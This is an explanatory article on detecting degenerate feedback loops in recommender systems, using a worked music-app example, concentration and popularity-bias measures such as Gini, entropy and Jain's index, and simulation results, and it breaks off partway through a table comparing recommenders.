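# Detecting degenerate feedback loops in recommender and production machine-learning systems

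## How a deployed model shapes its own training data

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large catalogue to show each person, such as songs in a music app, posts in a social feed or products in a shop. Most of these systems use a machine-learning model trained on records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. People could respond only to what an earlier version of the system showed them, so the output of one model determines much of the data for the next. This is called a feedback loop because a deployed model's outputs affect the data that later reach the same model, either as features (the inputs from which it predicts) or as training examples. Feedback loops are common, and many are harmless. A feedback loop is degenerate if it keeps narrowing what a system shows or learns about for reasons other than people's preferences or the merits of the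 items.

### Once round the loop

When someone opens the app, the recommender gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred items from a catalogue of millions, and a model scores each one. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) writes the score as a function s(u, i, c), the predicted value of recommending item i to user u in context c, which might include the time of day or the type of device. The system sorts the candidates by score and displays the top of the list. The person clicks on some items and ignores others, and the system logs both. Clicks become positive labels, and displayed items without a click become negative ones. The next retraining adjusts the model's scores to fit these labels, and the system uses the updated model to choose which items to display next.

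LinkedIn's feed follows this pattern closely. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a ranker that typically scores 512 candidate posts per request. It predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions, such as lingering on a post or commenting on it, and orders the posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. The training samples are impressions, meaning posts that the feed displayed, so a post that was never displayed leaves no training sample. The labels are the actions that members took. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily with new interactions.

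Past output can also return to the same system through popularity, which the ranker takes as an input. Hertel and colleagues found that popularity features improved AUC, a standard measure of ranking accuracy, by 2.5% for predicting which posts members would linger on. A post that the feed shows widely has more chances to collect engagement, which raises its popularity and can raise its score even if nobody retrains the model. This feedback alone does not make LinkedIn's loop degenerate, because popularity carries real information about quality, which is presumably why the features help.

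Some loops repeat much more often than once a day. *TAGR* (2026) describes the advertising system for live streams at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, which trains continually on small batches of incoming logs and periodically sends new parameters to the live servers. A separate model estimates how engaging and profitable a candidate would be. It learns from the same data stream, so the model that grades the recommendations depends on the logs they produce.

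Exposure is how often the system shows an item, not how often people click on or consume it. The logging policy is the rule the live system used to choose what to show while it recorded the log, including the probability of each choice.

### Two songs

Suppose a music app has one slot and two songs to choose from. Listeners click on song A 10% of the time and on song B 12% of the time, but the company doesn't know these rates. The app shows each song 100 times. By luck, A gets 11 clicks and B gets 9, so the app estimates their rates at 11% and 9%. With samples of this size, the worse song comes out ahead more than a quarter of the time. The app always shows the song with the higher estimate, so from now on it shows A.

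Suppose the next retraining comes after 10,000 more showings. A collects about 1,000 clicks, and its estimate settles at 10.0%. B collects none, because nobody sees it, and its estimate stays at 9%. B would be shown again only if A's estimate fell below 9%, which would require A to get fewer than 898 clicks. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000, and it shrinks as data on A accumulate. Meanwhile, the company misses about 200 clicks in every 10,000 showings.

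A's estimate started too high and B's too low, but only A's got corrected. An option with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the truth. An option with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average stays too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the expected observed average of every option is at or below its true mean if two conditions hold. First, a better record must never make the system less likely to choose an option. Second, when the system passes over an option, that option's exact record must not affect which of the others it picks.

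They work out the expected error exactly for the smallest case, in which the system shows each song once and gives the third showing to whichever did better, with ties going to A. If a and b are the true click rates, the expected error is −½·a(1−a)·b in A's estimate and −½·b(1−b)·(1−a) in B's. With rates of 10% and 12%, A's estimate is about half a percentage point too low on average and B's is almost five points too low. B's error is much larger mainly because ties go to A, and at click rates this low, most first rounds end with no clicks for either song.

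*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains why more data on A can't correct the mistake. The paper studies "greedy" systems, which always take the option that currently looks best. It defines a decoy as a false picture of the world that gives the correct rate for the option it ranks best, even though another option is actually better. For example, "A gets 10%, B gets 9%" is a decoy if A's true rate is 10% and B's is higher. The decoy and the truth predict the same results for A, so no amount of data on A can distinguish them. For problems with a finite set of possible pictures, the paper proves that a greedy system has a positive probability of getting stuck permanently if a decoy exists, and that it succeeds if there is none.

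That probability may be very small, and it depends on details. If the music app updated its estimates after every showing, an early run of failures would push A's estimate below 9% in about six cases out of ten, and B would be shown again. So the outcome in the two-song example can happen, and easily does in batch-trained systems, but not every system without exploration ends up there. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes a similar result for two options as an exercise. The task is to prove that the greedy rule permanently abandons one option after the initial trial with a probability at least on the order of the gap between their success rates.

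Background knowledge can also remove the decoy. If the company knew that the two click rates add up to 22%, then once it learned that A's rate is 10%, it would know that B's is 12%. Variety among users can have a similar effect. Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy systems succeed when users' situations differ enough and a linear model applies what it learns in one situation to another, because choosing what is best for one person then also gives the model information about others. This is somewhat reassuring for large recommenders, but it assumes that the model has the right form, and under looser assumptions about how rewards vary, the greedy system fails in almost all instances.

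The direct remedy is exploration traffic, a share of requests in which the choice is partly or wholly random. Suppose the app sets aside 5% of its 10,000 showings and chooses between the two songs with equal probability. B then gets about 250 showings and 30 clicks, and its estimate rises to roughly 11%. B would overtake A at the first retraining in about three cases out of four. The logging policy, which used to show A with probability 1, now shows A with probability 97.5% and B with probability 2.5%.

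Companies have reasons to limit exploration. Slivkins and colleagues point out that it can give the current user a worse choice to benefit later users, and that it needs engineering support that a purely greedy system doesn't need. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting tension between a firm's two goals for its logging policy, which are to give users a good experience now and to collect data for evaluating other policies later.

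### Why clicks and accuracy hold steady

During the trial, the app got 20 clicks from 200 showings, a click-through rate of 10%. The rate is still 10% after the app settles on A, so the dashboard shows no change when the better song disappears. B's 12% rate would reveal the loss, but the app has stopped collecting the data needed to measure it.

Offline accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Before releasing a retrained model, engineers usually test how well it predicts clicks in a part of the log held out from training. In the music app, nearly every row of the recent log records a showing of A. The model predicts a click rate of 10.0%, and about 10% of the rows contain a click. Its error on A has fallen from one percentage point after the trial to nearly zero, so measured accuracy has risen. The measurement omits the three-point error on B because B has no rows.

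Recommender systems receive feedback only on the items they recommend, as Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) explain in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. When engineers add that feedback to the training set, the data represent the catalogue less and less well, and when they add it to the test set, the test acquires the same blind spots as the model. Most research does not test for these effects. The review cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies of bias in recommenders tested their methods offline without ever updating the model. Its own search started with 347 papers and kept 24 that tried a remedy over repeated rounds of retraining or in live tests.

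A missing click can be treated as a sign of dislike only if the user saw the item. De Pasquale and colleagues note that a missing interaction may reflect a lack of exposure rather than a lack of interest. *Dear Algo* (2026) warns that unexposed items are not valid negatives, and that an offline benchmark predicts behaviour only under the exposure that produced the log. Even items with plenty of exposure can have misleading records, because clicks also depend on which items appear alongside them. For example, a decent song that the app always lists beside a hit will look worse than it is. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes competition, where an item tends to appear next to especially popular or unpopular alternatives, from overexposure, where some items appear more often than others.

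How badly this distorts offline tests seems to vary considerably. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compares model rankings based on ordinary, sparse interaction data with rankings based on dense data, where users gave feedback on far more of the items. How well the two rankings agreed depended on the dataset and the target of the evaluation, and no single test design was consistently best. An offline score may well be informative, but the log alone is not enough to determine whether it is.

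### Two meanings of "degenerate"

In the two-song story, listeners' tastes never change, so the true click rates stay at 10% and 12%. The problem is entirely in the estimates, which stay wrong because the data that would correct them are missing. The same narrow list can also arise when tastes do change. Suppose people grow fonder of a song the more they hear it, and A's true click rate rises from 10% to 14% while the app keeps playing it. The estimate for A is then correct. Exploration traffic would confirm that A is the better choice, and the app would keep playing it.

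Writers on the subject use "degenerate" in two senses. Engineers who run recommenders generally mean that the outputs grow more homogeneous over time, with popular items filling more of the lists. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) applies the word to changes in the user's interests. The paper separates the user's interest in each item, μ, from the system's internal model, θ. It defines interest as degenerate if the distance between μ and its starting value eventually exceeds any given bound. It calls the reinforcement of interest by repeated exposure an echo chamber, and reserves "filter bubble" for the system serving a limited selection.

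A perfectly accurate model would fix the first problem, because it would know B's rate, but it would not fix the second. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly still drove those interests to extremes. The first mechanism fits the definition of a degenerate feedback loop given at the start. Narrowing that follows a change of taste is harder to classify, because at each moment the system is showing people what they have by then come to like. Whether that serves them depends on whether one thinks their earlier or later preferences should matter.

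Real systems may well have both mechanisms at once, and they are hard to tell apart in a click log. A rising click rate for A could mean that listeners like it more, or that the app has got better at finding listeners who already liked A. Jiang and colleagues say a main limitation of their own work is that a user's interest can't be observed directly, so studying it requires a good proxy.

### Loops through other systems, and loops that help

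The music app's loop is easy to see because one model picks the songs and learns from the clicks. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) gave an early account of a less visible kind. It calls a loop direct when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one system may select the products on a web page while another selects the related reviews. Improving either system changes what people click on elsewhere on the page, and so changes the data that reach the other. The systems can even belong to different companies, since two investment firms' trading models can affect each other through the market.

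Suppose the music app also has a "trending" page, run by another team, that ranks songs by number of plays. The recommender shows song A, A collects plays, the trending page promotes A, and the extra plays enter the recommender's log as evidence of interest. Neither team would find the loop by reading its own code. For direct loops, Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomisation or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. They considered bandit algorithms, which balance trying options against exploiting the best one, the theoretically correct method, but doubted that these would scale to the number of choices in a real system. They also observed that all such loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when a model updates rarely.

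Feedback loops can be classified more finely by which part of the system the decision feeds back into. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types this way and illustrates each with a simulated platform. The platform has 1,000 users in two groups and recommends a single item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5. In most runs, group 1 is more interested in the item on average than group 2.

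| Type of loop | What the recommendation changes | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who stays on the platform | Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person's actual interest | Interests moved apart towards the extremes |
| Feature | The record of past behaviour that the model takes as input | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
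| ML model | Which examples enter the training set | Prediction errors vanished quickly for group 1, slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | The click itself | Predictions drifted about 0.2 away from true interest, upwards for group 1 and downwards for group 2 |

The two-song trap is an ML model loop, LinkedIn's popularity inputs make a feature loop possible, and a taste that grows with listening is an individual loop. The type of loop also matters outside recommendation, for instance when a lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to.

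The feature loop result is surprising because the loop corrected an error. Both groups had the same average interest, but the platform's records for group 2 started out 0.2 too low. Each round of recommendations produced new observations of what people did, and over 50,000 steps these removed the error. The correction depended on the new observations being accurate, which they may not be on a real platform. Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or reduce it. In the ML model run, group 2's errors eventually went to zero only because of accidental exploration, when noise in the records occasionally lifted one of the group's members over the threshold and the platform recommended the item and learned from the response.

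### Three questions for any diagnostic

A feedback loop can be harmless or even helpful, so finding one does not show that it is degenerate. A diagnostic for degenerate loops has to help answer at least one of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

We can tell from the music app's log, without an experiment, that exposure narrowed, because A went from half of all showings to all of them.

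Exposure can also narrow for reasons other than the model, such as a shrinking catalogue, a season or news event that draws everyone to the same few items, or tastes that converge because of something outside the app. Separating these causes from the model's effect requires some idea of what the lists and clicks would have looked like had the model chosen differently, and a log from a system that never varies its choices contains little information about that.

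Whether this loop reduces clicks depends on the songs' true click rates. If those rates were swapped, so that A got 12% and B got 10%, but the trial results stayed the same, the app would still end up showing only A, and the log would still lack B. The company would lose no clicks, though, because the click-through rate would rise from the trial's 10% to about 12%, the best that either song could give. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that even a perfectly accurate scoring function would give very unequal exposure, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. Measuring any loss of clicks requires showing B to some users to see how they respond. The loop also harms the musician who recorded B, who loses an audience under either set of click rates.

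## Measures of concentration and popularity bias

For a catalogue of millions of items, engineers have to summarize the exposure counts in a few numbers, and their choice of numbers affects what they find. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers measure as popularity bias: how popular the recommended items are, how unevenly the system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue, and how far the recommendations depart from the popularity of what each user already consumes. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

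Suppose the music app has five songs, A to E. At launch, each gets 20 of every 100 showings. Some months later the split is 40/25/20/10/5, and by the end of the year it is 70/20/10/0/0.

### How unevenly the system spreads exposure

Aggregate diversity is the number of different items the system shows to anyone, and catalogue coverage is that number divided by the size of the catalogue, n. Coverage doesn't measure how often an item appears, so it changes only when an item disappears completely or comes back. At the second stage, A has eight times as much exposure as E, but coverage is still five out of five.

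The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes frequency into account. Sort the items from least to most shown and call the exposure of the j-th item xⱼ. Then

G = Σ (2j − n − 1)·xⱼ / (n · Σ xⱼ)

At the second stage, the sorted counts 5, 10, 20, 25 and 40 get the weights −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 170, and dividing by 5 × 100 gives 0.34. Equal exposure gives 0, and the value approaches 1 when a single item in a large catalogue gets all the exposure.

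The entropy of exposure is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is item i's share of exposure and unshown items contribute zero. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of items, or the number of equally exposed items that would have the same entropy. The Herfindahl index is Σ pᵢ², and its inverse is another effective number of items. Dividing that inverse by the total number of items, n, gives Jain's index, which engineers first used to judge fairness in computer networks.

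| Measure | 20/20/20/20/20 | 40/25/20/10/5 | 70/20/10/0/0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs shown | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gini, all five songs | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Gini, only songs shown | 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Effective number, from entropy | 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Effective number, from Herfindahl | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The two Gini rows differ only in the denominator. An analyst who computes the Gini from a table of impressions can easily get the lower figure by accident, because songs with no impressions have no rows. That figure rises only from 0.34 to 0.40, even though two of the five songs are no longer shown. Since G(all) = 1 − c·(1 − G(shown)), where c is coverage, readers can calculate the higher figure if coverage is reported alongside the lower one. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes its Gini as a measure of evenness among the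 items reached, and reports coverage separately.

Entropy is more sensitive to the loss of rare items, and the Herfindahl index to the growth of dominant ones. For example, if showings of songs A to E are split 40/25/20/10/5, moving five from E to D gives 40/25/20/15/0, while moving five from B to A gives 45/20/20/10/5. The Gini is 0.36 either way, because it weights a transfer by the difference in rank between the two songs, and both pairs are one rank apart. The entropy-based effective number falls further when E disappears (to 3.7, against 4.0), while the Herfindahl-based number falls slightly further when A grows (to 3.4, against 3.5).

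The difference can be very large at scale. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, gave 1,000 simulated users identical lists of ten items from a catalogue of 10,000. They then replaced the items one position at a time with items that had not yet appeared on any list. After they had replaced nine of the ten positions, coverage and entropy (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) had reached 0.9, but Jain's index was still close to 0 because one item remained on every list.

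The reverse of this example is a system in which a single hit takes over one slot in every user's list. Jain's index would fall from 1 to about 0.01, while coverage and rescaled entropy would fall only to 0.9. The effective number from entropy would fall from 10,000 to about 5,000. Which measure gives the earliest warning therefore depends on how the narrowing happens, and a team that doesn't know this in advance probably needs at least two measures.

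### How popular the recommendations are

Concentration measures don't show which items gained exposure. A system that gives 70% of its exposure to an obscure song can have the same Gini coefficient as one that gives 70% to a hit. Telling them apart requires data on how popular each song was before launch. For example, suppose songs A to E had 500, 250, 150, 70 and 30 plays before launch.

Average recommendation popularity is the mean of these counts over what the system recommends. If every showing counts, it rises from 200 to 301 to 415 over the three stages. Schirmer and colleagues instead average over the set of recommended items, so each song counts once however often it appears. That version stays at 200 through the second stage and then jumps to 300. Novelty, a closely related measure, replaces each item's play count with −log₂ of its share of past plays, so rare items score higher.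 Averaged over showings, it falls from 2.9 bits to 1.4.

*On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems* (2024) also uses popularity correlation, the correlation between an item's popularity in the training data and how often the system recommends it. In the example, it is 0.98 at both the second and third stages. The measure depends on whether exposure rises with popularity but barely on how steeply it rises, so it would not reveal the decline from five songs to three.

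Long-tail share is the fraction of recommendation slots that go to items outside the popular "head" of the catalogue. Its value depends on where the head ends. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) defines the head as the smallest set of popular items that accounts for 80% of past interactions. In the music app, that set is A, B and C, and the long-tail share falls from 40% to 15% to 0%. If the head is instead the top 20% of items, it contains only A, and the share falls from 80% to 60% to 30%. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found studies that set the cutoff at the top 20%, 10% and 1% of items, and notes that their results differ.

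None of these figures says how much popularity users want. Popularity lift compares a user's recommendations with that user's history:

PL(u) = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

Suppose one listener has played songs A and B, with an average popularity of 375, and another has played D and E, with an average of 50. The app recommends B and C to both, with an average of 200. The lift is −47% for the first listener and +300% for the second. The mean, +127%, suggests that the app steers listeners toward more popular songs, although the first listener is getting less popular songs than usual. Lift can't fall below −100% but has no upper limit, so listeners with niche tastes dominate the average.

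Taking logarithms of the play counts and subtracting the averages reduces this imbalance, giving −0.6 and +1.4. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) calls for this kind of measure, one that is zero when recommendations match the user's baseline, keeps its sign, and gives less weight to a fixed difference between two very popular items than between two obscure ones. Multiplying every play count by the same factor does not change the log version as Schirmer and colleagues define it, although they object that it changes as interactions accumulate. Average recommendation popularity, by contrast, would double if everyone listened twice as much.

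Averages also miss differences in spread. A listener who plays A and E, the biggest hit and the most obscure song, has an average of 265. If the app recommends only B, the lift is just −6%. Schirmer and colleagues propose the popularity calibration error, which compares whole distributions. For each of m quantiles τ of the recommendations' popularity, they find the fraction τ̂ of the user's history that is no more popular than the value at that quantile. The error is the mean of (τ − τ̂)². If half of a user's recommendations have under 500 plays, half of that user's history should too.

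They applied this to a standard sequential recommender on four datasets of films, beers and place check-ins. On three of the four, the model mostly recommended items that were less popular than those in users' histories. Steering all users away from popular items then worsened the match on two datasets, raising the calibration error by 143% on the check-in data and 106% on the smaller film dataset. On the larger film dataset, the error fell by 10%. If past behaviour is a fair guide to what people want, a fall in the average popularity of recommendations is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

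In a feedback loop, a user's history may not reflect their tastes. After 10,000 showings of song A in the two-song app, everyone's recent history consists of A, and so do the recommendations, so the popularity lift is zero. Measures based on history detect a model that departs from what users have consumed, but they can miss an older loop that has already shaped that consumption. A history from before deployment would be a better baseline, where one exists, though tastes may have changed since.

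### Variety for one person and variety for everyone

All the concentration figures so far pool the exposure of the whole audience. An individual's variety can move in the opposite direction.

Suppose five listeners each play a different favourite song 20 times a week and nothing else, so each song has 20% of all plays. The app then recommends one of these songs, A, to the four listeners who don't already play it, and they split their 20 plays equally between A and their own favourite. Individual diversity has risen for those four, who now hear two songs instead of one, but collective diversity has fallen. A's share of plays has tripled to 60% and the other songs have 10% each, which raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.40 and reduces the effective number of songs from 5 to 3.4.

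In the reverse case, five listeners all start with the same 40/25/20/10/5 mix of songs. The app then plays each listener only one song all week, a different one for each person. Every listener goes from five songs to one, but the collective effective number rises from 4.1 to 5, so a dashboard that tracks only overall exposure would show an improvement.

Overlap between users helps separate these cases. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have in common divided by the number of items that at least one of them has. Analysts average it over all pairs of users. In the first story, overlap rises from 0 to 0.40, and in the second it falls from 1 to 0. The index doesn't depend on how often each person hears a song, so it stays the same if two people keep the same five songs but increasingly hear only one of them.

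An individual user's Gini also depends on which items are counted. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) computes each user's Gini only over the items that user has consumed, and the collective Gini over the entire catalogue. By the individual measure, the listener who went from a five-song mix to a single song falls from 0.34 to 0, the value for perfect equality. Conversely, someone who plays two songs ten times each has a Gini of 0, and playing three more songs once each raises it to 0.47. The number of distinct items, or the effective number, avoids both problems.

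In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, users who relied more on recommendations generally ended up with more even individual consumption than those who relied on them less. Within every run, though, individual consumption became less even over time. Following a group over time showed this decline in evenness, but comparing groups at one date did not. For the reason just given, it is hard to tell from the individual Gini alone how much of the decline was real narrowing.

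### Changes that come from the measurement

Any of these figures can move while the recommender behaves exactly as before.

Catalogue growth can change coverage and the Gini even when listeners hear the same songs as before. If the app with equal exposure adds five songs and has not yet shown them to anyone, coverage drops from 100% to 50% and the Gini rises from 0 to 0.5. The effective number stays at 5, so it is steadier, but it can't be used to detect a system that ignores all new songs. One solution is to track a fixed group of items that were available throughout and report on new arrivals separately.

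Small samples make exposure look concentrated. If an app picks each song uniformly at random from a catalogue of 10,000, with an average of one showing per song, chance alone leaves 37% of the songs unshown and produces a Gini of about 0.52. With ten showings per song the Gini is about 0.18, and with a hundred it is about 0.06. Quiet weeks and small markets will therefore look more concentrated than busy weeks and large markets.

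*From Insight to Intervention* (2026) counts an item as covered only if it appears at least five times, for reliability. This keeps a few chance showings from inflating coverage, but coverage still depends on traffic. In the random app, going from an average of five showings per song to ten would raise coverage by this definition from 56% to 97%. Drawing equal-sized samples from each period addresses this dependence more directly, and simulating a random recommender with the same traffic shows how much concentration to expect from chance.

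List length also limits the values these measures can take. A list normally contains each item at most once, so even the most repetitive system, which shows everyone the same k items, divides exposure equally among them. Rampisela and colleagues show that the Gini then reaches at most 1 − k/n. With five songs, the maximum is 0.8 for one-slot lists and 0.6 for two-slot lists, so a redesign that adds a slot can lower the Gini by itself. The minimum is above zero if the total number of slots doesn't divide evenly among the items, and it can be high when there are fewer slots than items. They therefore rescale each score so that the lowest attainable value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For the last stage of the example, with one slot, the rescaled Gini is 0.64/0.8 = 0.80. Rescaling makes lists of different lengths comparable, but it doesn't correct for sampling noise.

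Analysts also have to decide how much exposure to assign each position in a list. Few users may scroll to the tenth song, so counting it the same as the first can overstate its exposure. A common alternative weights position z by γ^(z−1), where γ is the assumed probability that a user goes on to the next item. With γ = 0.85, the tenth position counts for 0.23 of the first. Changing the assumed γ can change measured concentration even if the lists stay the same, as can a new screen layout that changes the true γ.

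Finally, many teams measure clicks or plays because they already have those data, but only exposure measures what the system does. Suppose that at the last stage A, B and C have click rates of 5%, 15% and 30%. Then 10,000 showings produce 350, 300 and 300 clicks. The Gini over all five songs is 0.42 for clicks and 0.64 for exposure, because listeners are more interested in the songs that the app shows less. A gap between the two can be useful in itself. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a case study of news recommendation, applies the Gini to both logged impressions and clicks across the sections of the news site.

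### How well the measures agree

Rampisela and colleagues ranked seven recommender models and found that the choice of concentration measure made little difference to the order. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. On a music dataset and a film dataset, τ was at least 0.71 between the rankings from any two of coverage, Jain's index, entropy and the Gini. However, the comparison included only seven models, and none of the correlations remained significant under stricter corrections for multiple testing.

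The measures' levels agreed much less. For the same recommendations from one model on the music data, coverage was 0.68, which suggests fairly broad exposure, while Jain's index was 0.13 and the Gini 0.78, which suggest extreme inequality. A fixed alarm threshold, such as a Gini above 0.8, is meaningful only for a particular catalogue, list length and volume of traffic.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which repeatedly asks language models to recommend brands, reports a correlation of −0.99 between the Gini coefficient and entropy on one subset of its data. That makes the two measures nearly redundant there, though the paper calls them complementary. It also reports that prompts framed for women produced fewer brands but spread the recommendations more evenly among them. As a result, the system looked roughly fair by the Gini coefficient alone but severely biased by the number of brands. This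 discrepancy again comes from the choice of denominator, and a high correlation in ordinary data does not rule it out.

To detect a loop, measures must agree on the direction of a change within one system, which is harder than agreeing on how to rank different models. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation* provides a test of this because it measures exposure before and after re-ranking in 20 comparisons. With ten-item lists, coverage fell and the Gini coefficient rose in 16 of the 20, and the long-tail share fell in 19. But the share of exposure going to the most popular 1% of items also fell in 14. In at least 13 comparisons, therefore, both the top 1% and the long tail lost exposure to moderately popular items. A team watching only the top 1% would have concluded in those cases that exposure was spreading out. Coverage fell by an average of 0.031 with five-item lists but only 0.007 with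 fifty-item lists.

### From "more homogeneous" to "degenerate"

A published procedure for machine-learning engineers combines several of these measures. Before deployment, engineers check the diversity of the model's outputs, for example with aggregate diversity or coverage of long-tail items, and compare the model's accuracy on popular and unpopular items. After deployment, they monitor whether the outputs become more homogeneous over time. If so, the system likely has a degenerate feedback loop.

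The accuracy comparison comes from *Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a testing package called RecList. A hit means the item a person chose next was among the model's top k recommendations. To compute hit rate by popularity, the tester groups the test cases by the chosen item's number of past interactions, for example under 100 and 100 to 1,000, and divides hits by cases within each group.

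When this method was tried on data from a sportswear shop, two models had almost the same overall hit rate, 0.197 and 0.199. But the first did 40% better on rare products, and the second did 200% better on the most viewed ones. The first model also recommended only about half as many different products as the second. Since the model with lower coverage predicted rare products better, neither coverage nor the bucket test can replace the other.

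A gap between buckets doesn't by itself show popularity bias, because models have less data on rare items and will usually predict them less well even if they don't favour popular ones. The test cases also come from the log. In the two-song app, the bucket for song B would be empty after the app settled on A, and its hit rate would be undefined. Log-based accuracy can also be a poor guide to which models are better. In the comparison described earlier, Parajuli and colleagues ranked 97 model configurations on film data using sparse logs and denser user judgements, and found a τ of at most 0.43 between the two kinds of ranking. Two models that did very well on the dense judgements came 38th and 40th under the log-based test that agreed best with those judgements.

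The last step of the recipe, inferring a likely loop from a rising trend, is the most doubtful. The Gini over five songs could also rise from 0 to 0.64 because A featured in a popular film, because A is a Christmas song and the year is ending, or because their label withdrew D and E and listeners preferred A to the remaining songs on its merits.

The trend in exposure can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it is the same in each case, but other information can make an innocent explanation more or less plausible. A seasonal rise should reverse, then recur a year later. Excluding withdrawn songs from the denominator removes part of the effect of a catalogue change. A real hit should also gain plays from people who search for it by name, although earlier recommendations may have prompted their interest.

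Recommendations can become more concentrated even when they have no influence on users. In *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025) trained four recommenders on successive two-year windows of activity from 2007 to 2017 on Goodreads, a social site for readers. For each window, they generated lists of 100 books for the users active in the following two months. Goodreads users never saw these lists, so the lists couldn't affect the later data, but the Gini of exposure still rose gradually for all four models.

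Goodreads introduced its own recommendations in 2011, so another feedback loop may have influenced the records. The researchers found no clear change around that date, and they think the trends more likely reflect growth in the catalogue, accumulating histories and changes in readers' behaviour. The Gini of readers' own interactions stayed fairly stable after 2012 while exposure in some of the models continued to concentrate, so the models were not simply following a growing concentration in readers' choices. The researchers leave open the cause of this difference.

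A team that relies on the trend can also miss a real loop. The two-song app collapsed at its first retraining and its exposure figures were constant from then on, so monitoring that began a week later would have shown no change. If the app had instead locked each listener into a different song, overall exposure could have stayed even throughout.

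## What mathematical models and simulations predict

Since a platform's log can't show what would have happened without the recommender, researchers also study feedback loops in mathematical models and simulations. They write the rules for both the recommender and its users, then run the same users with and without the feedback loop to learn which mechanisms could cause narrowing and which diagnostics would detect it. But they have to assume how people respond to what they see, and many of the results below depend on that assumption.

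### When interests run to extremes

Jiang and colleagues start with one user and one item that the system shows again and again. The user's interest in the item, μ_t, is positive if the user likes it and negative if not. After each showing it changes by an amount that depends on its current level and on a random draw ξ_t:

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t)

The earlier definition of degenerate interest is the weak form, which allows interest to come back after exceeding a bound (lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞, with probability 1). Interest is strongly degenerate if it moves beyond every bound and stays there (lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞). With several items, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in interest.

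Weak degeneracy can arise under mild conditions. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that interest does not rise at the next showing when its current level is μ. Theorem 1 requires a threshold μ° such that F(μ, 0) < 1 at or above it and F(μ, 0) > 0 at or below it, along with a continuity condition. That is, a high interest must have some chance of rising further, and a low interest some chance of falling further. An interest that moves up or down with equal probability meets this condition without reinforcement. So does an interest that tends to return to its starting level, provided its random fluctuations can occasionally be arbitrarily large. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of harm, since the large movements in interest may be brief or may take longer to occur than the service will exist.

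Strong degeneracy follows under two additional conditions (Theorem 2). The first is that no single step exceeds some fixed size c. The second is that the average step is greater than some ε > 0 when interest is high enough and less than −ε when it is low enough, so high interest rises further on average and low interest falls further.

The simulated users in the paper click on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in the item. A click adds δ to μ, and a missing click subtracts δ. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so μ changes by 0.46δ on average. At μ = −1 the average change is −0.46δ. If δ is positive, items the user likes a little become items the user likes a lot.

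Jiang and colleagues' simulation draws each item's δ uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half are negative. A click on one of those items reduces the user's interest in it, as when a listener tires of a song, and high interest tends to fall back. Jiang and colleagues apply Theorem 2 to every item, but its drift condition fails for items with negative δ. The runaway interests in their results come from the items with positive δ.

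### Which recommenders get there fastest

In Jiang and colleagues' main simulation, the system shows five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders over 30 runs and measured how quickly interests moved away from their starting values. In a separate test, they let the catalogue grow in proportion to either time (about 50,000 items by step 10,000) or the square root of time (about 600).

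| Recommender, fastest first | How it chooses the five items | Effect of a growing catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Takes the items with the largest δ | Neither growth rate stopped it |
| Oracle | Takes the items with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly | Neither growth rate stopped it |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item and takes the highest draws | Only the faster growth stopped it |
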